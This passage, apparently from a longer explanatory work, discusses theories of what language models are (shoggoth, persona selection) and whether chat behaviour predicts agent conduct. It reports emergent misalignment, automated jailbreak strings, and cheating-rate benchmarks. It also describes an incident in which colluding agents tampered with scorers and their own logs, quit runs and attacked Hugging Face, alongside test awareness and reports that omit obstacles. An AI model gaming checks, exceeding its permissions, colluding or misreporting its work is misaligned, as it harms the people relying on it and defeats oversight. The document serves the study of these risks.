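People and models can therefore both overlook a real influence and offer a plausible reason instead. The addition example is stranger, because an adult who adds 36 and 59 on paper and reports carrying the 1 is almost certainly right. Carrying was a deliberate step that they can remember, whereas Nisbett and Wilson mostly studied influences on choices and judgments. A model can misdescribe even a simple procedure, and because it learned to explain from human writing, it is likely to describe what a person would have done, which makes the mistake hard to spot.

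A user can treat a model's explanation as an argument whose steps need checking. Auditors do this with an accountant's total when they ask for the receipts and add up the figures again instead of relying on the accountant's memory. Researchers can go further with a model than with an accountant because, as Singh and colleagues point out, they can observe all of the model's internal computation, although they can interpret only some of it so far.

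## Whether researchers should treat language models as aliens, programs or humanlike characters

Researchers can interpret only part of a model's computation, so they fill the gaps with a general picture of what the model is. Marks and colleagues describe three: a rigid program that matches patterns, an alien creature whose goals and thoughts nobody can understand, and something like a digital human. The choice affects how researchers supervise the model. A program has no intentions, so testing its output may be enough. An alien might behave well for reasons of its own and stop without warning. A digital human would be more familiar, because people already know much about human character.

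### The space of possible minds

The idea of AI as alien is older than language models. In his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), asks readers to imagine a map of every possible mind. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ too much from one another. Possible AIs are spread over the whole map, and two of them may have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

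Yudkowsky's argument rests partly on counting. A trillion bits allow 2 to the power of a trillion different descriptions, so a claim about every mind that can be described in a trillion bits has roughly that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one such mind exists has as many chances to be true. He concludes that nobody should claim that all minds do something, or that none do. He thinks people make such claims because they imagine themselves in the mind's place, which usually gives the wrong answer.

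In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. Even people who seem as different as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had brains that were nearly identical in structure. An intelligent creature from another planet would still have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring. An AI need not care about any of these, and its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom repeated the argument with little change in his book *Superintelligence*, according to *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014).

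Both arguments are about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Developers train language models on human writing, which might keep the models fairly similar to human minds. Bostrom similarly suggests that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit human motives, though he advises caution even in that case.

Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values and dispositions. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short article for general readers, describes nearly the opposite experience. It says that humanlike behaviour appears to be the default with current training, and that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it. The two claims don't strictly conflict, because Bostrom was writing about final goals and Anthropic about behaviour. But anyone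 who thinks humanlike dispositions are rare and difficult to achieve needs to explain why they now appear so readily.

### Simulators and the shoggoth

Early alignment researchers mostly imagined an AI as an agent with a goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions. In September 2022, a pseudonymous writer called janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that language models such as GPT-3 were none of these. A language model determines how a text unfolds much as the laws of physics determine how events unfold, without having a goal. It can produce the lines of an honest scientist or a villain without being either. In one case janus described, a user got a poor answer to a question, then a good one after asking how a very intelligent AI would answer it. Like GPT-3's answers to nonsense questions, the poor answer had been a plausible way to continue the text.

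On this view, ChatGPT was less of a change than it seemed when it appeared in November 2022. It was as alien as its predecessors, but this was harder to see because post-training made it respond as the same polite character every time. If developers had rewarded the model for writing that it was Darth Vader, it would have written that instead. So its correct description of itself as a language model didn't prove that it knew what it was.

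Soon afterwards, a Twitter user known as Tetraspace drew the idea as a cartoon. It showed GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and GPT-3 after post-training as the same monster holding up a small smiley face. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told *MIT Technology Review* that it sometimes seemed as if aliens had landed and people hadn't realised because the aliens spoke very good English. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI to predict human writing need not make it think like a human, just as an actor can play a drunk convincingly while sober.

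People disagree about what the shoggoth is supposed to show. One contributor to the online discussion *What is the best argument that LLMs are shoggoths?* complains that the image sometimes means only that models think differently from people, and sometimes that their true goals are horrific. Only the first claim is easy to defend, but anyone who accepts the picture because of it may come away believing the second. Admirers of Lovecraft add that a shoggoth is frightening because nobody can understand it, and that it need not have any motive a human would recognise. Others prefer to imagine a pile of masks with no face underneath.

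The person who started the discussion wanted evidence of a foreign way of thinking, which proved hard to supply. Contributors pointed out that models predict the next word far better than people can and hold much longer texts in memory at once. But these could be specialised skills, like a chess master's memory for positions, rather than signs of an alien mind. Someone cited the quarrelsome early Bing chatbot, and the questioner replied that being manipulative, silly or nasty is rather human.

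Arithmetic mistakes were a better example. A person who can reliably add three-digit numbers can usually add five-digit numbers too, but the models of the time often could not. One contributor attributed this to tokenization, which can split a long number into awkward pieces. Another accepted this explanation but thought it was irrelevant, since a system that makes mistakes for that reason is still not adding as a person does.

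Another contributor proposed a thought experiment in which researchers measure how every person and every language model thinks, then sort them all by similarity. They would surely get one group of people and one of models. This is probably right, because people and models differ in their senses, how they learn and how much they have read. But the grouping would be little help in deciding how to supervise models. Accountants trained in two countries might also fall into separate groups and still make the same mistakes.

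A technical point from the same discussion makes a hidden schemer somewhat less likely, at least in models of the usual design. Everything such a model carries forward from one word to the next can be recalculated from the text so far, so it has no private memory that lasts through a conversation. It would have to form a secret plan again from the text at each step, or hide the plan in the words themselves. Either could happen, but both would limit how complicated the plan could be.

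### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues start from the same distinction between the model and its characters, but reach a much more reassuring conclusion. Under their persona selection model, published in February 2026, a language model learns during pre-training to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. They claim that post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, and that users mainly interact with this character. If so, it may be a mistake to say that the network has beliefs and goals, but reasonable to say that the Assistant does, much as readers discuss what Hamlet wants.

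The best evidence comes from what models learn beyond their training examples. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to put security holes into code when users had asked for ordinary programming help. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In a related experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

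These results are bewildering if training only adds separate habits. They make sense if each example also changes the model's estimate of who is speaking. The estimate can be written as a rule from probability theory:

new odds = old odds × (how often a saboteur would write this / how often an honest helper would)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model at first assigns a 1 per cent probability to the Assistant being a saboteur, or odds of 1 to 99. A saboteur would write insecure code half the time, and an honest helper would do so by accident 1 per cent of the time, so each insecure program multiplies the odds by 50. After one insecure program the odds are 50 to 99, or about 34 per cent. After a second they are 2,500 to 99, or about 96 per cent. The model now assigns a high probability to the Assistant being a saboteur in other conversations too, including those about politics or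 medicine.

A remedy follows from the same rule. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, a saboteur and an honest helper would both write it. The ratio is then about 1, and the odds do not change. Researchers tested this approach, called inoculation prompting, by training a model on the same insecure code but changing the requests so that users asked for it. The model did not become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully. They regard the probability rule as only a rough guide, since post-training does more than adjust odds.

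Training a model on plain statements about a character can have a similar effect. Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many sentences stating that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of Pangolin's replies. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. The model didn't have to believe it was Pangolin to do this, since an author who knows a character speaks German will write that character's lines in German.

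Marks and colleagues find further evidence in what assistants say about themselves. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers had no reason to teach these claims, but a human character might well make them. This evidence is weaker than the training experiments because a system that merely copied common phrases would also write "our ancestors".

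Other characters in the training text are machines. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning to be about concealing a secret goal, the model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips. Its post-training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but an AI that wants to fill the universe with them is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, including Bostrom's 2012 paper. Marks and colleagues therefore want developers to add stories about admirable AIs to the training text.

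Their remaining evidence comes from inside the models. When researchers strengthen a feature that responds to sarcasm or flattery in human writing, the Assistant becomes more sarcastic or flattering. In a version of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, Miles Wang and colleagues found a feature that strongly controlled the bad behaviour and also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Christina Lu and colleagues found a pattern of activity that tracks how much a character resembles the Assistant. The pattern already existed in base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. When the researchers shifted a chat model's activity away from the Assistant-like end, it responded as if it had forgotten that it was an AI.

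If these findings hold up, supervisors know roughly what to look for. Dangerous behaviour would come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and researchers could learn how a model represents deception by studying how it responds to the many deceptive people in its training text. Developers would also have to consider what each part of their training implies about the assistant's character. For example, if they want an assistant to keep its instructions confidential, training it to say it doesn't know them would reward a lie and might make it more willing to lie elsewhere. They could avoid this by training it to say that it can't share them.

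### Mistakes no humanlike character would make

Some language models could solve advanced mathematics problems but ranked 9.11 as greater than 9.9. Schoolchildren make the same mistake when they read the digits after the point as whole numbers, but people who have mastered calculus rarely do. Researchers who treat models as humanlike characters need to explain why this mistake occurs alongside such advanced skill.

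Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may have believed the claim, or may have been unable to write the character any better. The number may also have nothing to do with the character, perhaps because it is part of a coded message. Only this last explanation would count against the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues think that models' odd mistakes usually resemble an author's ignorance. On their view, when an assistant miscounts the r's in "strawberry", the network is portraying someone who can count, but the network itself lacks the correct number.

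Marks and colleagues give a similar explanation for a stranger example. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning trace, began its answer by calling it incorrect, then apologised and called it true. Few people would change their minds twice about such a sum, though an actor given contradictory stage directions might give a similarly confusing performance. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network had learned two things about the Assistant that conflicted here: that it is knowledgeable, and that it tends to answer "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic.

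Some failures come from text that no human would find persuasive. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of apparent gibberish that made chat models comply with harmful requests. The search looked for strings that made the model start its reply by agreeing. The rest of the reply then tended to comply, because a character who has just agreed to help will probably do so. Marks and colleagues compare the gibberish to getting the author drunk, which leaves the character's values unchanged but makes the author unable to portray them properly.

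These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory hard to refute, because almost any unhumanlike mistake could be explained as a failed attempt to portray a human. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their theory predicts humanlike intentions, while the network's abilities determine how well it carries them out. Someone who relies on an assistant's arithmetic has to worry about those abilities as well as the character's intentions, and the theory is little help in predicting where the abilities will fail.

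### Shoggoths, routers and operating systems

Even if the Assistant is a humanlike character, something other than that character might influence what the system does. Marks and colleagues compare several possibilities, three of which differ mainly in the degree to which the network has goals of its own.

| View | Where goals come from | What supervisors would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The network, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons | Search for goals behind the character |
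| Router | The personas, and a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Also check which persona is active and what training rewarded |
| Operating system | Only the personas | Make sure that the Assistant has good values |

On the shoggoth view, the network plays the Assistant as an actor plays a role and could use the character for its own ends, but it has no human psychology. It might stop playing the Assistant in a situation unlike any in its training. On the operating-system view, the network runs the Assistant without any purpose of its own. *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a post about training methods, concludes that shaping the persona might be most of what developers need to do if the operating-system view is right, but would not be enough if the shoggoth view is right. It places current models somewhere between the two.

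The router view is less dramatic than the shoggoth view, but if it is right, some kinds of monitoring could still fail. Marks and colleagues give an example in which developers train a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to portray a knowledgeable character who lies. Or it might normally portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob is honest when he says he doesn't know, so a monitor that looked for signs of lying in the model's internal activity might find nothing, even though the system as a whole was misleading the user.

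When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it didn't write a poem. It continued the request as if it were part of a data file for a programming tool, as a base model might, and nothing in the text was sinister. This gives little support to a strong version of the shoggoth view, in which an agent with its own goals is always at work in the network, because such an agent might be expected to show itself when the Assistant is absent. But an agent that was good at hiding would also produce dull text, so the observation can't rule one out.

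### The coin-flip test

One experiment did find the Assistant's preferences outside the Assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between two tasks. The task is to calculate the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, and to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue the user's sentence.

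Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time, "tails" 1 per cent and something else the remaining 11 per cent. Counting only heads and tails, heads, the preferred result, had a probability of 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.01), or about 99 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a fair coin.

The researchers repeated the test with five tasks the model preferred and five it did not. They paired each preferred task with each of the others, once with the preferred task on heads and once with it on tails, for a total of 50 messages. The model consistently favoured the result that led to its preferred task, so a bias towards the word "heads" does not explain its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent.

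Post-training had therefore changed how the model continued a user's words, even though developers train it to write the Assistant's. A model that only predicted text would have no reason to expect the coin to land in the Assistant's favor. The result is otherwise hard to interpret, because it is consistent with each view. On the shoggoth view, the network has acquired preferences like the Assistant's. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits now also affect other text the model writes. The model may instead have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. Safety training might also explain part of the effect, at least when the unwanted task was harmful, since the same model changes the subject when given the opening lines of instructions for making anthrax.

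Marks and colleagues don't think such observations do much to settle which view is right, but they matter in practice because a model's preferences can affect text that users don't think of as the Assistant's opinion. If someone asks a model to simulate a customer or predict how a negotiation will end, the result may lean towards what the Assistant would prefer.

### Whether the theory will hold for future models

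Researchers most easily recognise features that resemble human concepts, so they may overlook stranger ones. Marks and colleagues raise this problem and compare it to searching only where there is light. Features that a model keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those it learns later, which would make the evidence look too favourable to their theory. One study they cite found that under 1 per cent of the features it examined were specific to the post-trained model. But even a few such features can matter, and they often relate to refusals, false information and questions about the model's emotions. The experiments with insecure code and bird names avoid the problem because they test behaviour, which researchers can observe without interpreting the network.

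Reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt tasks and reward success, creates a larger uncertainty. Programs have learned chess and Go this way without any human games to imitate, so they can't have borrowed their goals from a human character. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* identifies reinforcement learning as one of the main methods developers are now expanding to make models more powerful. As models learn more from rewards, their pre-training on human writing may explain less of their behavior.

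Marks and colleagues reply that training tends to reuse what a model has already learned, much as evolution made wings, flippers and hands from the same bones. A model that can already portray a helpful expert has little need to develop a new kind of agency to act as one. The evidence on whether post-training teaches anything fundamentally new is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, which fits the view that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. In another, small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Developers expanded post-training considerably during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not get the impression that their theory had become less useful. They still think it might become less useful, particularly if models come to run factories or work with kinds of data that people never handle.

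*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory for today's models but argues that it will fail for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Human writing contains no real example of a superintelligence, so the model would have to extrapolate from its current Assistant. It would develop its values through vast numbers of rewarded tasks in mathematics and programming, rather than through a lifetime of experience and reflection as people do. The post argues that such different processes are unlikely to produce the same values, even from a similar starting point.

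Some readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no benevolent superintelligence to imitate either, so the problem isn't unique to language models. Another expected the traits strengthened by post-training to persist as the model grew more capable. This reader thought that if a powerful model turned against people, it would more likely be because its good conduct had always been superficial. Nobody can test these predictions directly yet, so a humanlike character today would be limited evidence about a much more capable successor.

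### Copies, memory and identity

Language models differ from people in some ways that are clear from how companies run them. Messages in one conversation may go to different computers, each running a copy of the same model, so the copy that writes the tenth reply may have written none of the first nine and works from their text. A person asked about a report they wrote yesterday can try to remember writing it, but an assistant in a new session usually has only the report, perhaps with some notes, and reads it much as a stranger would. It also starts without any instruction that the notes leave out.

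Asking a second copy of a model is also less useful than asking a second person, because both copies have the same blind spots. A model's bad habit affects every office that uses it, not just one desk as a clerk's would. But shared faults can also help supervisors, because a fault they find in one copy is a warning about all the others.

The words a user sees are also only one sample of what the model could have written. If a model gives a 55 per cent probability to an answer that begins "Yes" and 45 per cent to one that begins "No", the user sees only one answer, which may sound quite firm.

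A human character doesn't fit this way of existing well. Marks and colleagues list traits they would like an assistant to have, such as being comfortable without lasting memories and able to coordinate with many copies of itself. Few people or fictional characters have needed these traits, so the training text contains few examples of them. Where examples are missing, an assistant may react as a human would, even when that doesn't suit its situation, as with the vending machine manager's blazer.

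### Looking for alienness in conversation

*Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist*, a 2026 forum post, describes spending time with models to look for alienness. The writer had expected to find deep differences, perhaps emotions with no human counterpart, or models that could explain chemistry but were baffled by human ethics. After two months the writer had noticed almost none, and the only clear difference in the post is that people sleep. Techniques that work with people also seemed to work with models, which did better when given a little appreciation or told why a task mattered.

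The writer, an admitted beginner, did not run controlled comparisons. Conversation is also a poor way to look for this kind of difference, because training on human writing leads to humanlike text whatever the underlying computation. If a model had an emotion that no human has felt, there would be no name for it, and the model would probably describe it as something more familiar because it learned to write from people.

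Long contact can also change the observer. One commenter on the post worried that people are quick to see personhood where there is none, and can easily lead a model towards the answers they hope for. Another described trying this deliberately, by giving a model a name and a cartoon face that was designed to seem cute but had no bearing on how the model worked. After about a week of working with it every day, this commenter had a gut feeling that something about it was real.

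The post's practical advice is easier to check than its view of what models are like inside. Anyone can give a model the same hundred tasks with and without an explanation of their purpose and count the mistakes. If the model makes fewer mistakes with the explanation, the explanation is worth including, whether it helps because the model resembles a person or because careful instructions tend to precede careful work in the training text.

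### Which differences matter for checking

The argument about humanlike prose relies on the claim that AI systems still differ from people in ways that matter for checking them. Supervisors can accept this without settling the dispute over shoggoths. Even under the persona selection model, which makes the best case for treating assistants as humanlike, the network may fail where the character it portrays would not. Examples include the mistakes with decimals and letters, and the model that described carrying the 1 when it had added by another method. Particular mistakes disappear as developers improve their models, but there is still reason to expect unfamiliar ones, because models learn from text in a way no person does and the same copy answers everyone.

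The evidence about motives suggests more of a resemblance between models and humanlike characters. When training makes a model behave badly, it often acts like a malicious person or a science fiction villain, and researchers have found some of the same features in both. This resemblance would make bad intentions easier to recognise but no less dangerous, since people with familiar motives do a great deal of harm.

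A supervisor can therefore reasonably use knowledge of people to guess what an assistant will try to do, but should test the work to find out whether the assistant succeeded. Nobody has ruled out that models have goals outside the Assistant persona. A friendly conversation with the Assistant is unlikely to reveal any such goals, because post-training has shaped the model's behaviour most in that setting.

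## Whether good conversation shows that a model will behave well at work

Much of the work people give language models is no longer conversation. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, opening files and running commands for minutes or hours before it reports back. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended has often chatted with the same model for months, and may rely on those chats as an employer relies on a job interview.

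Interviews are a mediocre guide to how even people will perform at work. In a 2022 review, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.42 between interview ratings and later job performance when every candidate answers the same planned questions, and 0.19 when the interviewer has no plan. A user's ordinary chats with an assistant are more like the unplanned interviews.

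### Fluent models that cheat at very different rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the scorer, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

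The figures for the Claude and Grok models and for Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
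| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All eight models write fluently, but the worst cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Knowing the developer doesn't help much in predicting cheating either, since the rates for the three Google DeepMind models range from 8 to 63 per cent.

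Gray Swan did not ask people to chat with the models and guess which would cheat, so these figures don't rule out that a careful listener could tell. But a quality that all the models share can't show which of them will cheat. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues found a similar problem within conversation in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. Across 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, the best and worst models differed by 15.9 percentage points in how consistently they did helpful things, and by 38.6 points in how consistently they avoided harmful ones. A user who mainly noticed helpfulness would have missed the larger difference.

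Gray Swan's results also give a little support to the intuition. The company sends models messages designed to trick them into helping with chemical or biological weapons, and records how often this works. Three of the newest models have scores for both these attacks and cheating.

| Model | Successful chemical attacks | Successful biological attacks | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
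| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, so the ones that behaved better under attack in conversation also cheated less at work. But with only three models, two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six. The conversations were hostile and carefully planned, which makes them more like a demanding structured interview than a friendly chat.

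Asking a model to describe its own character seems less promising. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* summarises a study in which seven models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did. Most job candidates would also describe themselves favourably. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) reports that researchers could measure such traits reliably in 18 models and adjust them precisely. A reliable questionnaire gives consistent results, but someone would still have to compare them with the models' behaviour at work before using them to predict cheating.

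### Knowing a rule and breaking it

Interviewing a model about workplace rules, like interviewing a job candidate, shows whether it knows them, and models usually do. But METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) concluded from reasoning traces that AI systems that cheated in its tests knew users did not want them to.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same in tests of hacking skill. It counted an action as cheating if a model went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. All five models cheated without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when asked afterwards they called it wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own exceptions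 as acceptable, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. A supervisor who had read only Sol's concerns might well have expected it to follow the rules.

Telling a model not to cheat helps up to a point. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records of their work. With the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Even so, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four models an instruction against cheating increased the tendency. A manager could not identify these models from a polite promise to comply.

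In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran the most direct test of whether a model that converses well will also behave well at work. They let a model learn to cheat on real programming tasks from the company's own training. The model then did worse things that nobody had taught it, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code. After ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Safety training that covered more varied situations worked better.

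If a model's training examples are conversations, it can learn to behave well in conversation without learning to behave well at work. But MacDiarmid and colleagues set out to produce a badly behaved model, so their experiment does not measure how common this gap is among models that companies release.

### Reports that leave out obstacles

An agent can also follow every rule and still mislead the person who reads its report. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the two models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of its alignment tests, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work.

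Suppose an agent has to add up a shop's sales from 12 monthly files and can't find the one for March. It adds up the other 11 and writes a clear summary with a plausible total. The arithmetic is right, and nothing in the wording suggests that a month is missing. The shop's owner could find the gap only by counting the months or checking a record of which files the agent opened.

GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests, so good conduct in one kind of work doesn't guarantee it in another. The omissions may be fairly easy to reduce, since OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, made them substantially less frequent. Similarly, models often fail to correct a user's false assumption while doing another task but reject it when asked directly. A user can also ask an agent what it was unable to do, though it would be safer to check the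 answer against the record of its work.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in the period under investigation. About 700 went on to join the attack.

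A summary published under the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes an agent that concluded it could not solve its task legitimately and started the exchange of messages. Within a few hours, more than 50 other agents were taking part, and they quickly found a general way to cheat. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject an answer if it detected cheating, so they spent much of their effort making the cheating look legitimate, including by trying to alter the records of their own work.

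Investigators who read the reasoning traces of the agents that attacked Hugging Face found that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked, in order to trick it or tamper with it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, citing OpenAI, gave a different explanation in July, which was also the natural assumption, that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Traces can leave out real influences, though probably less often in a long project like this one. The investigators' account covers only the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, from a period that OpenAI chose.

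The agents behaved in some ways like employees of the American bank Wells Fargo, thousands of whom opened accounts that customers had not requested because they were under pressure to meet sales targets. The agents also faced targets that some of them could not meet honestly, and they shared a shortcut. They divided up the work, and the agent that had started the exchange handed its project to another with the same task and a larger budget. Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring software. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, points out that one agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

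Other parts are much less like an office. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, abandoning their tasks, to gather information for what they called the "collective". Few employees would give up their jobs to find out how an auditor works, but an agent has no salary or career to protect, and the other agents were mostly copies of the same model. Relying on copies also removed a safeguard that large organisations usually have. Among 1,200 people with different temperaments, a fair number would probably refuse to join such a scheme or would report it, whereas copies of one model tend to respond alike.

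The incident can't show whether chatting with the agents would have revealed their tendencies. An internal OpenAI model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 5 per cent, so hardly anyone outside the company could have formed an impression of the main model involved.

OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, which gives models difficult or impossible tasks and a chance to go beyond what they are allowed to do. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what it was allowed to do in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, objects that a model could get this result by faking good conduct.

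The objection has some force because GPT-6 Astra often detects when it is being tested. The newsletter Transformer reports that it mentioned this in its traces much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were therefore not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would at work. The same doubt applies to the low scores in Gray Swan's tracker, but much less to the high ones, because cheating in half of its runs is strong evidence that a model tends to cheat.

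### When reasoning about character works

People who think of a model as a character have made some good predictions about training. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, learning to cheat led a model to sabotage. When the researchers described cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct disappeared. These results fit the persona selection model, as did those of the experiments with insecure code. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study that again found more serious misconduct in models that had learned to cheat.

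Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a similar inference in a report on Gray Swan's tracker. An employer reasons the same way about an employee who fiddles small expenses. Evidence from training supports this reasoning for models too, at least when they have learned to cheat through rewards.

Traits can also carry over from conversation to work. OpenAI's o3 falsely told some users that it had run code on its own laptop, which was a reason to worry about how it would behave at work. It later took part in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents pursue shared projects for weeks. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* describes how o3 invented a phone, a budget and a contact list of 93 people, and at worst drew the other agents into its inventions.

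A pleasant conversation is poor evidence of a model's character because models with good and bad characters can behave almost identically in one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest model gives a polite, helpful reply 99 per cent of the time, and a model that often cheats gives one 98 per cent of the time. By the rule for updating odds from the previous section, one good reply multiplies the odds that the model is honest by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. Suppose also that, given an easy opportunity to cheat at work, the honest model resists 99 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. Resisting once multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.40, or nearly 2.5. It would take about 89 good replies to provide as much evidence, even if each reply counted as a separate piece of evidence, which it wouldn't if the replies came from copies of one model in similar conversations.

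The false claim to own a laptop was informative because an honest assistant would rarely make it. A supervisor can therefore learn from invented facts and broken promises in conversation, but their absence is only weak evidence that a model will behave well at work.

### Changes in practice and the reasons for them

Some institutions have begun to require evidence that doesn't depend on how well a text reads. Several of these changes have causes other than misleadingly fluent text.

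Companies increasingly monitor the full record of an agent's work. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes monitoring all of these records, including reasoning traces, and requiring a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. OpenAI says it made these changes because of the danger of harmful hacking, whether by a user or by the model itself, and doesn't mention people trusting a model because it converses well.

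The evidence suggests that such monitoring works at present. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25. But monitors make mistakes. NIST, the US standards agency, uses software to search transcripts for cheating. It has people confirm the cases the software reports and warns that the software may miss others.

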